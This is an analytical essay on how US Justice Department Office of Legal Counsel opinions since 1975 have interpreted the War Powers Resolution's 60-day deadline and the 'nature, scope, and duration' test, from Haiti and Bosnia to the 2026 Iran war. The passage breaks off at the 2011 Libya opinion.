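# Executive branch legal opinions that narrow statutory limits on presidential force

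## The statute and the office that interprets it

The War Powers Resolution, a United States statute of 1973, requires presidents to report certain uses of military force to Congress and to end, within 60 days, any fighting that Congress has not authorized. Judges have dismissed the lawsuits that sought to enforce that deadline, so the officials who plan and order military operations rely mostly on executive branch lawyers to tell them what the statute means. The most important of these lawyers work in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose opinions the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. Over five decades, executive branch lawyers have read the statute and the Constitution in ways that leave presidents considerable room to use force without Congress's approval. The latest test of those readings is the war with Iran, which President Trump began on February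 28, 2026 without a vote of Congress. Senators narrowly rejected a measure to halt the war on September 24, as Mascaro (2026) reported in *Senate rejects resolution to halt the Iran war as gas prices*.

### How the Constitution divides war powers

The Constitution divides war powers between Congress and the president. Article I gives Congress the power to declare war, to raise armies and maintain a navy, and to make rules for governing them. It also forbids any spending from the Treasury without an appropriation. Article II vests the executive power in the president and makes the president commander in chief. *Congressional Authority to Limit Military Operations* (Elsea, Garcia and Nicola, 2011) found that the ratification records reveal little about what the individual clauses mean, though the founders evidently wanted to keep these powers from being concentrated in one branch.

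Much of the later argument depends on a change of wording at the Constitutional Convention of 1787, when the delegates replaced a congressional power to "make" war with a power to "declare" it. Lawyers have generally read the change as leaving the president free to repel sudden attacks. The legal scholar John Yoo goes further, arguing that a declaration by Congress formally recognizes a war but does not start it.

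Early practice does not fit that reading well. During the undeclared naval war with France in the late 1790s, Congress passed statutes allowing the navy to capture certain French armed ships, and the Supreme Court described the conflict as an "imperfect" war, in which only people with special authority could fight. To Elsea and colleagues, this suggests that Congress had the power to set the scope of small wars as well as large ones. But they also note that early Congresses seem to have acquiesced in military action they had never explicitly approved, and the executive's modern case grows out of such acquiescence. The hard cases fall between repelling an attack and waging a full war, such as air strikes, rescues, peacekeeping missions, and short campaigns that do not respond to an attack on the United States.

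### The working parts of the War Powers Resolution

Congress wrote the *War Powers Resolution* (1973) in the last stage of the Vietnam War. President Nixon vetoed it, and Congress overrode the veto on November 7, 1973, with four votes more than the required two-thirds in the House. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Overview of the War Powers Resolution* (1984) records that Nixon had called two provisions unconstitutional: the automatic deadline and Congress's power to order forces home without the president's signature.

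Section 2(c) is the closest the statute comes to a rule about when a president may fight at all. In it, Congress declared that presidents may send forces into hostilities only if Congress has declared war, Congress has specifically authorized the force by statute, or an attack on the United States, its territories or its forces has created a national emergency. Read as binding law, this would rule out most of the uses of force presidents have ordered since, but the executive branch has never read it that way. Within weeks of the override, the State Department called section 2(c) a "declaratory statement of policy", and the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) wrote in 1984 that conceding the list was complete would greatly shrink the president's power. This position obviously serves the executive's interests, but it has some support in the drafting history. According to OLC, the two houses had disagreed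 over whether the list should bind, and the Senate gave way to the House, which wanted only a statement of policy. In 1975 the State Department's Legal Adviser offered a rival list of six situations in which the president could order combat without Congress, including rescuing Americans, protecting embassies and carrying out security commitments in treaties, and added that no list could be exhaustive.

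The enforceable provisions start with section 4(a), which requires a president who deploys forces without a declaration of war to send Congress a written report within 48 hours in any of three situations. Section 4(a)(1) covers forces sent into hostilities, or where circumstances clearly indicate that hostilities are imminent. Section 4(a)(2) covers forces that enter a foreign country equipped for combat, and 4(a)(3) covers substantial additions to a combat-equipped force already there. Every report must explain the circumstances, the legal authority and the expected scope and duration, but only a report under 4(a)(1) triggers a deadline for ending the use of force.

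Section 5(b) sets that deadline and ties it to the 4(a)(1) report. The president must end the use of force within 60 days of the date the report was submitted or due, whichever is earlier, unless Congress declares war, specifically authorizes the operation, extends the period by law, or is physically unable to meet because of an armed attack on the country. The president can add up to 30 days by certifying in writing that the safety of the troops requires the extra time while they withdraw.

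According to Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, operations began on February 28 and the administration sent its report on March 2, so the 60 days ran out on May 1. Because a president has 48 hours to report, fighting can last up to 62 days before the deadline. If Trump had certified a need for the full extension, the deadline would have been May 31. If he had sent no report, it would still have been May 1, because the report was due on March 2.

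So under the statute's text, a president cannot avoid the clock by staying silent. But someone has to decide that a 4(a)(1) report was due, and presidents have taken care not to decide it. They usually describe their reports as "consistent with" the War Powers Resolution, without naming a subsection. The Congressional Research Service (2017) counted 168 reports from 1975 to March 2017, only one of which cited section 4(a)(1). President Ford sent that report in 1975 after the seizure of the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship, and by then the military action was over. The Office of Legal Counsel explained in 1984 that successive administrations had thought it important not to be forced to state which subsection applied to a deployment.

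The 60-day period in section 5(b) looks more like a window in which Congress can approve an operation than a licence for the president to run one, though it is commonly misread as a licence. Against that misreading, the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) cites section 2(c) and section 8(d), under which the statute gives the president no authority to use force that the president would otherwise lack. Section 6 also sets a fast timetable that requires committees to report a bill authorizing the operation, and each house to vote on it, before the 60 days are up. However, the statute does not categorically ban a president from using force alone, as Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Flawed War Powers Report on Iran* points out.

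The statute's limits depend on the word "hostilities", which Congress left undefined. The House committee that drafted the bill reported that it chose "hostilities" over "armed conflict" because the word was somewhat broader. The committee meant it to include a confrontation in which nobody has fired but there is "a clear and present danger of armed conflict". In 1975 the State Department told Congress that it understood the word to mean American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with opposing units, and imminent hostilities to mean a serious risk to American forces from hostile fire. A naval blockade during a ceasefire easily fits the committee's description, but under the 1975 definition a lawyer would have to ask how recently anyone had fired and how serious the danger of more firing was. Just Security considers the committee's meaning the better guide to what Congress enacted,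 and doubts that the executive's later views deserve much weight when a law was passed over a president's veto. It also acknowledges that the executive's definition has generally prevailed.

In 2023, Congress tried to close part of the reporting gap by creating a separate duty to report incidents in which American forces take part in an attack or hostilities, whether attacking or defending. The duty is listed as section 1543a in the U.S. Code's War Powers Resolution chapter. A president can be required to make this report without the 60-day clock starting.

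Section 5(c) was meant to be the quicker remedy. It let Congress order forces out of unauthorized hostilities abroad at any time by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass but do not send to the president. In 1983, in *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court held legislative vetoes of this kind unconstitutional in a case that had nothing to do with war. The Office of Legal Counsel treated section 5(c) as void from then on, and noted that the House's own counsel had called it presumptively invalid. The House still prints the provision in its manual, with a note to read it in light of *Chadha*. Congress responded to the ruling by creating a fast track in the Senate for joint resolutions of removal, but a president can veto those, and an override takes two-thirds of each house. Members still use both kinds of resolution. In June 2026 the Senate joined the House in voting to direct the removal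 of forces from the war with Iran (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*).

Under Section 8(a) of the War Powers Resolution, lawyers may not infer authorization from a spending bill or any other statute unless that statute specifically authorizes the use of force and states that it does so for the purposes of the Resolution. Nor may they infer it from a treaty, unless Congress has passed implementing legislation that meets the same standard. In the view of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the executive could fairly have treated many appropriations for a war as implied consent to it before 1973. Because Section 8(a) rules out that inference, OLC concluded, a president without a specific statute must rely on the inherent powers of the office. Congress wrote the rule to stop presidents from inferring consent it had not given, but the rule also pushed executive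 lawyers toward broader claims about the Constitution.

Section 8(d) does not resolve those claims. In its first half Congress disclaimed any intent to alter the constitutional authority of either branch, and in its second half it denied giving the president any new authority. The section therefore neither removes nor supplies the constitutional power to launch a particular strike.

### What OLC is and why its opinions bind

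The Attorney General has advised presidents and heads of departments on the law since the Judiciary Act of 1789, and now delegates most of that work to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). According to the U.S. Department of Justice's page *Office of Legal Counsel*, requests usually come from the Counsel to the President, executive agencies and other parts of the Justice Department, and concern questions that are particularly complex and important or on which agencies disagree. In the early 1980s, OLC also advised the National Security Council on war powers. OLC told its staff in *Best Practices for OLC Opinions* (2005) that it may advise only the executive branch, so it does not advise Congress or the courts.

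The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) issues its formal opinions as signed memoranda, but it also gives advice by e-mail and in conversation. *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010) calls all of this advice "controlling". It also tells OLC lawyers to give great weight to earlier opinions and, on questions about how power is divided between the branches, to look especially to precedent and historical practice. Both instructions are ordinary legal caution, but on war powers they also have a cumulative effect, because an operation that one opinion approves becomes part of the practice the next opinion can draw on.

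In *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism*, Clarke and Epps (2025), the first of whom worked at OLC for six years, find the legal case for treating these opinions as binding surprisingly weak. The 1789 Act and its modern successor both refer to the Attorney General's "advice and opinion", and the earliest Attorneys General wrote letters that recommended a course and left the decision to the recipient. In 1882, when some Interior Department officials were slow to follow an opinion, Attorney General Benjamin Brewster told President Arthur that such opinions were "advisory only". President Wilson ordered departments to treat them as binding in 1918, during the First World War, and in 1979 President Carter required agencies whose heads the president can dismiss to submit their legal disputes to the Attorney General. Neither order is as broad as OLC's present claim to control the whole branch.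 Clarke and Epps conclude that the executive branch, not Congress or the Constitution, gradually invented the binding opinion.

The office once held a more modest view of its own authority. In *The Force and Effect of the Opinions of the Attorney General* (1974), the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) concluded that the Attorney General's opinions had only limited binding effect on other agencies and that the president need not follow them. The president is still exempt, but by custom the opinions have become more binding on the rest of the executive branch. In February 2025, Executive Order 14215 formalized that custom by making the legal opinions of the president and the Attorney General controlling for all executive employees in their official work (White House, 2025). An admiral or a Pentagon lawyer who thinks OLC has misread the War Powers Resolution has no authority inside the government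 to act on that view.

In many fields this would matter less, because someone would sue and a judge would decide. But OLC acknowledged in a 2010 memorandum that it often faces new questions that courts are unlikely to resolve, and that its advice may then "effectively be the final word". War powers is a leading example. Just Security stresses that neither Congress nor any court has endorsed OLC's test for when a president may use force without congressional authorization. OLC's reasoning is also not always public. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), senators were still asking for the opinion behind the administration's claim that hostilities with Iran had ended.

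### Three separate questions

Arguments about a military operation often run together three questions that have different answers and rest on different evidence.

- *May the president start it without Congress?* This is a question about Articles I and II. OLC answers it by asking whether the operation serves an important national interest and whether its expected nature, scope and duration fall short of "war" in the constitutional sense. In Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*, a newsletter essay, that second condition appears as the only limit OLC acknowledges.
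- *Does the War Powers Resolution apply to it?* Here the argument is about statutory words: whether there are hostilities, whether the president introduced forces into them, and whether they have since ended.
- *Is the 60-day deadline constitutional?* Nixon thought not. OLC accepted in 1980 that Congress could impose it, and POGO's *Trump Must Justify Iran War to Congress Now*, from a government watchdog group, describes that as the executive's long-standing position.

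Executive Functions' *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy* describes how the administration could have responded to the Iran deadline. It could have refused to comply on the ground that the statute was unconstitutional, or claimed the 30-day extension. Instead, Trump wrote to Congress on May 1 that the hostilities had "terminated" with the April ceasefire. His response addressed whether the statute still applied and did not challenge the deadline's validity, even though he had suggested in public, as Anderson notes, that a duty to seek authorization after 60 days would be "totally unconstitutional".

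It also did not show that the war had been lawful on its first day. Tess Bridgeman, a former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, made this point at a session summarized in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026). She argued that the date that mattered was February 28, when the president should have gone to Congress, and that the clock is only a backstop for a president who fails to. A one-night strike can therefore violate the Constitution well before the deadline, and an operation that was lawful at the start can become unlawful on day 61. To justify fighting past the deadline without a vote, the president's lawyers must show that the president had the power to start the operation, and they must also either read the statute so that the clock is not running or conclude that Congress had no power to set it.

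## The 1980 opinion that Congress may set a deadline

### Scalia's advice on evacuating South Vietnam

In April 1975, seventeen months after Congress enacted the War Powers Resolution, South Vietnam was collapsing and President Ford wanted troops to help evacuate people. Rod Hills, a White House lawyer, gave the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) an hour to explain what legal limits applied. Antonin Scalia, who then led OLC, recorded the advice two days later in a two-page memorandum, *Use of Troops in Vietnam and Cambodia* (1975).

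Section 2(c) lists the few occasions on which a president may send forces into hostilities. Evacuation is not one of them, and Scalia accepted that the wording "would clearly prevent" everything the White House was considering. But he reasoned that Congress meant section 2(c) only to express its interpretation of the Constitution, and that in section 8(d)(1) it had disclaimed any intent to alter the president's constitutional authority. If the Constitution already allowed a president to evacuate Americans by force, section 2(c) did not forbid it. Scalia thought the Constitution did allow it, though he doubted that the power covered a mission that rescued only foreigners.

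Congress had also cut off money for involving American forces in hostilities in or around Indochina. Scalia answered that soldiers who merely protected an evacuation would not be involved in hostilities. He admitted that this was open to dispute, and advised keeping the operation as limited as the one in Cambodia the night before.

The legal scholar Oona Hathaway has suggested that this memo "marks the beginning of the end of the War Powers Resolution". Dudziak (2023), in *The Unhappy Legal History of the War Powers Resolution*, repeats that judgment and adds that Congress could not correct an interpretation it had never seen, since the memo became public only after scholars sued for it. That complaint is fair about the memo but less so about its position, which the State Department had already stated publicly in 1973. The result was not extreme either, since *Legal Assessment of the War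 Powers Resolution* (Koffsky, 1993), a Justice Department review, found that even supporters of the statute thought its list should have included protecting American citizens.

Scalia's method had larger consequences than his result. Under that method, whoever decides what the Constitution already allows the President to do also decides how much section 2(c) limits the President. OLC made that decision in an hour in April 1975.

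### What the president may start

In February 1980 Iran was holding American hostages, and the Attorney General asked OLC how the War Powers Resolution affected the president's power to use force. John Harmon, who led OLC under President Carter, replied on February 12 in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Presidential Power to Use the Armed Forces Abroad Without Statutory Authorization* (1980). He considered three kinds of operation:

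- keeping forces abroad at some risk of a clash, as the fleet in the Persian Gulf region then was;
- sending an expedition to rescue the hostages, or to retaliate if Iran harmed them;
- repelling an assault that threatened vital American interests in the region.

Harmon concluded that the president could order all of them without Congress.

Harmon conceded that early in the country's history, one could perhaps have argued successfully that the framers meant presidents only to direct wars that Congress had declared and to repel sudden invasions or rebellions. But he held that the limits on the president's power at any given time depend on "historical practice and the political relationship between the President and Congress". Presidents had often used force without prior approval, and Congress had often gone along with it. Harmon took that pattern as evidence of what the Constitution allows.

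Harmon's evidence was strongest for deployments that start no fighting, such as the naval expedition that "opened up" Japan. He also found a long record of rescues and reprisals that did involve fighting, from Jefferson's use of the navy against the Barbary pirates to the *Mayaguez* incident of 1975. He cited President Truman's intervention in Korea as precedent for helping an ally repel an invasion, but added that a president could not sustain such a war without Congress's approval, because Congress has to pay for it.

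Some of this history is weaker evidence than it appears. Harmon offered the Barbary conflict as a famous early case of a president acting alone. Thirteen years later, Koffsky, then the acting head of the same office, pointed out that Jefferson had told Congress the navy could not "go beyond the line of defense" without its approval, and had then asked for and received authority to take the offensive. Koffsky also noted that a branch of government does not make a practice constitutional by repeating it. Dudziak objects to the whole method of treating one president's action as evidence of the next president's power. Under that method, Korea, a huge and destructive war that Congress never authorized, becomes a precedent when it could as easily count as an outlier.

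Harmon also read the statute narrowly. He agreed with Scalia that section 2(c) does not restrict the president, relying on a conference report in which the two houses explained that the later sections did not depend on it. He doubted that "hostilities" had to include sporadic attacks on American forces stationed abroad. He also doubted that forces who fired back in self-defense had been "introduced" into hostilities, because he took that word to imply a decision to put them there. The 60-day clock does not run for operations outside the statute, so these readings affect how often it runs.

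### Why Harmon accepted the deadline

Harmon dealt with the 60-day limit in one paragraph on the last page. He wrote that Congress may impose it "as a general constitutional matter", for two reasons. First, he thought the 30-day extension left a commander in chief enough flexibility "under any scenarios we can hypothesize". Second, in practice, the limit makes the president persuade Congress that the fighting needs to continue, and Harmon did not think this burden unconstitutionally intruded on executive power.

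A deadline makes it easier for Congress to end a president's war. Without one, Congress has to pass a law over a likely veto, so the president can keep fighting with the support of only slightly more than a third of one house. A deadline requires the fighting to stop unless both houses vote to continue it, so either house can end the war by doing nothing.

Harmon then stated a more general principle, that Congress may regulate the president's use of inherent powers by statute. A president can therefore have the constitutional power to begin an operation and still have to obey a law that limits it. This principle may matter more for later disputes than the length of the deadline.

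But Harmon said the limit had to come from a law. He rejected section 5(c) because Article I requires legislation to go to the president, and a concurrent resolution does not. He took this position three years before *Chadha*, and the same objection applies to the June 2026 concurrent resolution on Iran. Under Harmon's opinion, Congress could set a general deadline in advance, but it could not decide when to end a particular war without passing a law.

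The same twelve-page opinion contains one of OLC's broadest accounts of the military action a president may start and its plainest acceptance of a limit on how long that action may continue. These positions are more consistent than they appear. If presidents gained power because Congress acquiesced, a statute passed over a veto is good evidence that Congress has stopped acquiescing. Most of the examples Harmon cited also came from before 1973, and the later ones were short rescues and evacuations. None shows a president lawfully fighting past a deadline set by Congress.

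In practice, though, the power to start an operation has mattered more than the limit on continuing it. A president can use the power immediately and alone, but the limit takes effect only if the president's lawyers agree that there are hostilities and that 60 days of them have passed.

### The case against any deadline

Most of the executive branch did not share Harmon's view, and Carter's State Department had been careful not to adopt it. In 1977 its Legal Adviser told senators that the administration did not "challenge" section 5(b) and would follow it as a matter of policy, but he would not call it constitutional.

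President Nixon had set out the objections in his veto message of October 1973. He argued that Congress could not take away "by a mere legislative act" powers that presidents had properly exercised for almost 200 years. He also objected that the deadline let Congress make foreign policy through inaction. He believed the statute would have prevented an effective response to the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

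Later administrations improved on this. When President Reagan signed a 1983 law authorizing the Marines' mission in Lebanon, he wrote that his signature did not concede that he would need Congress's approval once the 60 days ran out. In 1988 the State Department's Legal Adviser, Abraham Sofaer, asked how Congress could end an independent constitutional authority "by the mere passage of time". If the Constitution empowers a president to protect Americans under attack on day 59, that power does not obviously end on day 61 because the two houses could not agree on a bill. In 1990 Secretary of State James Baker told a House committee that the first Bush administration considered the 60-day limit unconstitutional and would act on that belief.

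The Office of Legal Counsel's 1984 overview of the statute described the 60-day deadline without ruling on it. It cited Harmon's 1980 opinion as authority for the president's power to rescue the hostages in Iran or to retaliate for harm to them, but the citation did not indicate that the opinion also accepted the deadline.

### The 1993 reassessment

In 1993 the Clinton White House ordered a review of war powers, and on June 9 Koffsky sent the National Security Council the Justice Department's position. He wrote that Harmon's opinion was apparently the only executive branch statement that affirmatively accepted section 5(b). He largely agreed with it, contrary to the State Department's recent view, and supplied the legal argument missing from Harmon's single paragraph.

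Koffsky's argument relied partly on concessions by Sofaer, who took the opposing view. Sofaer had testified that Congress could generally stop a military operation by cutting off its funding, and that it could authorize a particular operation for only 60 days if the president kept some room to act when circumstances changed. Koffsky thought it would be odd if Congress could end an operation by withholding money but not directly by statute. A defender of the president could reply that the Constitution expressly gives Congress control of spending but not the power to recall troops.

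The Supreme Court case *Little v. Barreme* (1804) helps to answer that reply. During the naval war with France in the late 1790s, Congress authorized the seizure of certain American ships sailing *to* French ports. The executive ordered the navy to seize ships sailing *from* French ports as well, since the law would otherwise have been easy to evade. Chief Justice John Marshall implied that the order would probably have been valid if Congress had passed no law on the subject. The seizure was unlawful because Congress had passed a narrower law. Koffsky took this to suggest that Congress can limit military action that a president might otherwise order alone. The case is a much closer match than anything Nixon cited, though an imperfect one, because it arose in a conflict whose limits Congress had set from the start.

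Koffsky rejected the argument that, because one house can end an operation by refusing to act, the deadline is a legislative veto. He pointed out that the limit comes from the 1973 statute, which Congress enacted by the constitutional procedure, including a veto override. Any law with an expiry date works the same way, since a minority in one house can block its renewal.

Koffsky also partly answered Sofaer's question. He believed that courts would probably uphold section 5(b) on its face, meaning as a general rule, but that it would be unconstitutional in some extreme circumstances. His example was an evacuation still under way when the extension runs out. He would not conclude that the president had to abandon the troops still in the combat zone. He added that he would think very differently about a much shorter deadline, since 60 days is long enough both to make a case to Congress and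 to conduct a fairly substantial military operation.

This seems to be the strongest position anyone in the executive branch has taken on the question. It explains why a president might have to act after the deadline in a real emergency, but doesn't treat that possibility as a reason to ignore the deadline in every war. The memo had little chance to influence public debate, however, because the government kept it private until it settled a lawsuit. The Knight Institute's *Newly Released Office of Legal Counsel Memos Shed Light on Government's View* announced the publication of 15 such war powers memos in 2022.

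### The opinions of 2001 and 2002

Two weeks after the attacks of September 11, the Office of Legal Counsel's *The President's Constitutional Authority to Conduct Military Operations Against Terrorists* (2001) concluded that Congress cannot apply the statute's reporting rules or its deadline to a president who is responding to an attack on the United States. The opinion acknowledged in a footnote that the statute's wording covers such a response, but argued that Congress had no power to regulate the president's emergency authority in this way. Otherwise, it argued, a president might be unable to deal with an emergency that outlasted the deadline, merely because Congress had failed "for whatever reason" to pass a law.

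Harmon had been unable to think of a scenario in which the deadline would leave the president too little flexibility, and this argument was an attempt to supply one. But it turned Koffsky's exception for extreme cases into a rule for a whole category, whether or not the president had time to get a vote. Congress passed an authorization three days after the September 2001 attacks, so those events did not support the worry about flexibility. The reasoning also does not help a president who attacks first, because it rests on the power to respond to an attack, which Congress recognized in section 2(c).

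A year later, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) widened the president's power to start a war. Its *Authority of the President Under Domestic and International Law* (2002) advised that the president had constitutional authority to use force against Iraq to protect American national interests, and treated earlier statutes as a supplement to that authority. President George W. Bush had signed a new authorization for the Iraq war a week before, but the White House had asked OLC to leave any new authorization out of its analysis. Executive Functions' *A Different Way for Congress to Confront the President on War Powers* sets out a resolution in which Congress would declare that this opinion and others like it are not a constitutional basis for using force.

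### What officials claimed in 2026

By the Iran deadline in May 2026, the president, the vice president and the secretary of state had all called the War Powers Resolution unconstitutional. Executive Functions notes that they did not explain why, and Trump's letter to Congress that month avoided the claim. Lawfare finds that Trump has rejected the statute in public but has not openly defied it.

Officials who make this claim can point to a long tradition. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Poole on the War Powers Resolution and the Iran War* (2026), Bryce Poole writes that every president since Nixon has called the statute unconstitutional, but the record up to 1993 is more mixed. Koffsky found that the Carter administration never did, and that the others had objected to at least some provisions, though not necessarily to the whole statute. Much of their agreement concerned the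 concurrent resolution in section 5(c), and nobody in the executive branch had challenged the reporting rules on their face. Most of the leading scholars Koffsky surveyed thought Congress had the power to set the deadline.

The disagreement is over whether Congress can limit the president's power to use force. Nixon and Sofaer treated that power as a fixed constitutional grant that no statute can reduce. Harmon and Koffsky treated most of it as power the president may use until Congress restricts it by statute. Historical practice cannot settle the question in the president's favor, because presidents mostly acted where no statute forbade them. *Little v. Barreme* supports Harmon and Koffsky. The argument that the deadline is unconstitutional looks weak when the president chose to start the war and had 60 days to seek a vote. It is stronger when the president is responding to a continuing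 attack, and stronger still when troops cannot get out in time.

### Whether the opinion still stands

The Office of Legal Counsel has not publicly withdrawn the 1980 opinion. It still posts the opinion on its website, where it notes only one reversal, on a side issue. Harmon had concluded that the War Powers Resolution did not cover military personnel on loan to the Central Intelligence Agency, because the Senate had voted down an amendment on the subject. In October 1983 his successor, Theodore Olson, reviewed the Senate debate, found no remarks that supported Harmon's account of it, and reversed that conclusion, but he left the paragraph on the deadline unchanged.

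In January 2009, the Office of Legal Counsel disavowed a claim, made in several of its opinions from 2002 and 2003, that Congress had no authority over the treatment of captured enemy fighters. It has published no similar statement about the 60-day limit. The 2001 opinion conflicts with Harmon's 1980 opinion only where the president is responding to an attack.

OLC could have reversed Harmon's opinion in secret. Koffsky's memo was not public for 29 years, and the U.S. Senate letter of June 2026 also requested any OLC opinion that justified starting the Iran war without authorization. Harmon's opinion was public but not available free online when commentators cited it during the Libya intervention of 2011, and the law professor Jack Balkin posted a copy with the deadline passage quoted in full (Balkin, in *The 1980 OLC Opinion on the Constitutionality of the War Powers Resolution*). Unless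 OLC has privately replaced the opinion, government lawyers who want to adopt the president's public view of the deadline would have to overrule Harmon or explain why his reasoning does not apply, unless they conclude that the clock is not running.

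## The view that only a "war" needs Congress's consent

In his 1980 opinion, Harmon listed operations that a president could start without Congress, but he gave no general test for when an operation was too large for a president to start alone. OLC supplied one in three opinions, on Haiti in 1994, Bosnia in 1995 and Libya in 2011. OLC reads Congress's power to declare war as covering only fighting that amounts to "war" in the constitutional sense. Under this reading, a president may order anything smaller without a vote if it serves an important national interest.

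In *Syria Insta-Symposium*, Marty Lederman (2013), who worked at OLC under three presidents, calls this position a "third way" between two extremes. The traditional view is that a president needs Congress's approval before using any force abroad, unless an attack on the United States must be stopped before Congress can act. OLC took the opposite extreme on Iraq in 2002, when it said a president can start even a full-scale war alone to protect national security. Lederman thinks neither view describes what presidents have done since the Second World War. They obtained Congress's approval for Vietnam, both wars with Iraq and the conflict with al-Qaeda, but acted alone in smaller operations such as Panama and Somalia. He allows that Korea and Kosovo may be exceptions.

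This record is good evidence that presidents have acted as if there were a limit, but weaker evidence that they felt legally bound by one. *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict*, a law review article, points out that presidents who asked for Congress's approval often added that they did not need it.

According to the same article, the idea of a limit long predates the three opinions. In 1970 William Rehnquist, then the head of OLC, wrote that presidents had to go to Congress once hostilities reached "a certain scale". But the executive branch kept this view to itself for most of the Cold War, perhaps partly because nuclear deterrence relied on the president's claimed power to order a devastating attack at once. In 1993, Koffsky's review gave the Clinton White House a list of factors that it would need the following year to decide whether a proposed operation would be a war. The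 factors included whether the operation would be "extensive in scope and duration" and whether it was defensive.

### Haiti, 1994

Haiti's military had driven out the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide. On September 18, 1994, without a vote of Congress, Clinton ordered an invasion by up to 20,000 troops to restore Aristide. The operation had begun when former President Carter and two colleagues persuaded the military leaders to give up power, and the troops landed the next day without a fight. Senator Robert Dole and other senators asked for the legal basis. Walter Dellinger, who led OLC, answered in a letter of September 27.

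Taylor, in *The Haiti Precedent*, a column from that autumn, sets out the three grounds that Dellinger combined:

- **A provision in a 1993 spending law.** It expressed the "sense of Congress" that no money should go to military operations in Haiti unless the president first sent a report making certain statements. Clinton had sent one on the day he ordered the invasion (Clinton (1994), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Deployment of United States Armed Forces*).
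- **The structure of the War Powers Resolution.** Dellinger argued that its reporting duty and deadline assume that presidents sometimes start hostilities without approval.
- **The character of the operation.** Given its circumstances, Dellinger concluded, it was not a "war" of the kind that only Congress can declare.

The spending provision gave Dellinger's argument little support. As Taylor noted, a "sense of Congress" has no legal force, and Dole had proposed this one as a limit on the president. Congress also had in mind a few hundred troops who would train police and build roads. Dellinger did not claim that the provision authorized an invasion.

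The phrase "nature, scope, and duration" comes from the argument that the Haiti operation was not a war. Robert Chesney, a specialist in national security law, reproduced the central passage in a digest published by Georgetown Law. Dellinger pointed to the invitation from Haiti's legitimate government, but denied that an invitation always keeps a deployment from being a war. He gave particular weight to the limited risk that American troops would meet serious resistance, or suffer or inflict substantial casualties. Another reason he gave was that the plan avoided extreme force, such as a "preparatory bombardment".

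The Haitian government that consented was in exile, and the men who controlled Haiti's army had not consented when Clinton gave the order. Dellinger also reasoned that a large enough force would deter resistance and so reduce the expected fighting, which means that under his method, sending more troops can make an operation less like a war.

Taylor thought the order to invade Haiti was unconstitutional, but was relieved by how narrow Dellinger's letter was. Dellinger had not relied on the invasions of Grenada or Panama, and Taylor expected few future targets to offer the same mix of consent, low risk and a helpful provision in a spending law. That prediction was reasonable in 1994 but turned out wrong, because OLC later made "nature, scope, and duration" a general test that did not depend on the special facts of Haiti.

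Benedict Cohen, a senior Republican aide in the House, recalled at a 1999 panel that both houses had passed a statement that Clinton should have sought approval before the Haiti operation, by 236 to 182 in the House and 91 to 8 in the Senate (Federalist Society's *Separation of Powers and Foreign Policy*). Many of the Republicans who voted against it in the House wanted stronger language. OLC later cited Haiti as an example of practice that both branches understood to be lawful, even though most of Congress had criticized Clinton for not seeking approval first.

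### Bosnia, 1995

A year later, Clinton wanted to send about 20,000 ground troops to Bosnia, where the warring parties had just reached a peace agreement. NATO allies and other countries would provide twice as many. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Proposed Deployment of United States Armed Forces into Bosnia* (1995), Dellinger advised that the president could send the American troops without a statute authorizing it.

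Dellinger gave "considerable weight" to the parties' consent and the mission's protective purpose. The parties had invited the troops and guaranteed their safety, so there might be little or no resistance. The troops would not try to conquer territory or, as in the planned invasion of Haiti, to change a regime. The allies had also agreed to withdraw if the peace agreement broke down completely. Dellinger added in a footnote that a protective purpose does not by itself keep an operation from being a war.

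Dellinger also set out the case against his own conclusion. He admitted that the risk of sustained conflict was arguably more than negligible, unlike in Haiti. Until then the United States had mostly used aircraft and ships in the former Yugoslavia, and he called ground troops "an essentially different, and more problematic, type of intervention". They are more likely to suffer casualties and harder to bring home. If fighting escalates while they are there, Congress may find its power to declare war "effectively foreclosed", because it can no longer choose freely whether to enter the war. He wrote that there was therefore arguably a greater need to get Congress's approval at the outset.

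This is the best argument in the three opinions for asking Congress early, and Dellinger's answer to it relies on predictions. The parties were already largely observing a cease-fire, they wanted the troops there, and the allies planned to leave if the agreement failed. He therefore thought the deployment was not "war" in any sense of the word. His answer is persuasive if the predictions are sound, but if they fail, Congress is in the position he had warned about, with 20,000 Americans already on the ground.

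Dellinger's remarks at the 1999 panel suggest where he would draw the line. He would ask whether a war was likely to outlast the two years for which the Constitution lets Congress fund an army at one time. He was inclined to think that President George H. W. Bush had needed Congress's approval for the 1991 Gulf War, because sending more than 500,000 troops against one of the world's largest armies committed the country well beyond what Congress had paid for. For smaller operations, he thought Congress's funding of a worldwide military strongly supported the president's power to move it around. That is a serious argument about how the Constitution works in practice, but it is hard to reconcile with section 8(a), in which Congress told lawyers not to find authorization in spending laws.

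Dellinger also used Congress's statements selectively. To support the Bosnia mission, he cited a 1993 law expressing the sense of Congress that NATO should take on new kinds of conflict. A 1994 provision expressed the sense of Congress that no money in that year's defense spending law should pay for American troops to take part in a Bosnian peace settlement. He noted it in a background footnote but did not discuss it. Neither provision was binding, and the money in the 1994 law was for a fiscal year that had ended. But he had counted a provision of this kind as one of his three grounds on Haiti, so he should have addressed the 1994 provision too.

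### Libya, 2011

In March 2011 Muammar Qadhafi's forces were about to retake the rebel city of Benghazi, and Qadhafi had promised "no mercy". On March 17 the UN Security Council authorized force to protect civilians, and American strikes began two days later. In *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011), dated April 1, Caroline Krass, the acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), recorded the advice the office had given before the strikes. Under the test as she stated it, which OLC has used since, the president may order an operation without Congress's consent if it serves a sufficiently important national interest and if its anticipated nature, scope and duration do not make it a war.

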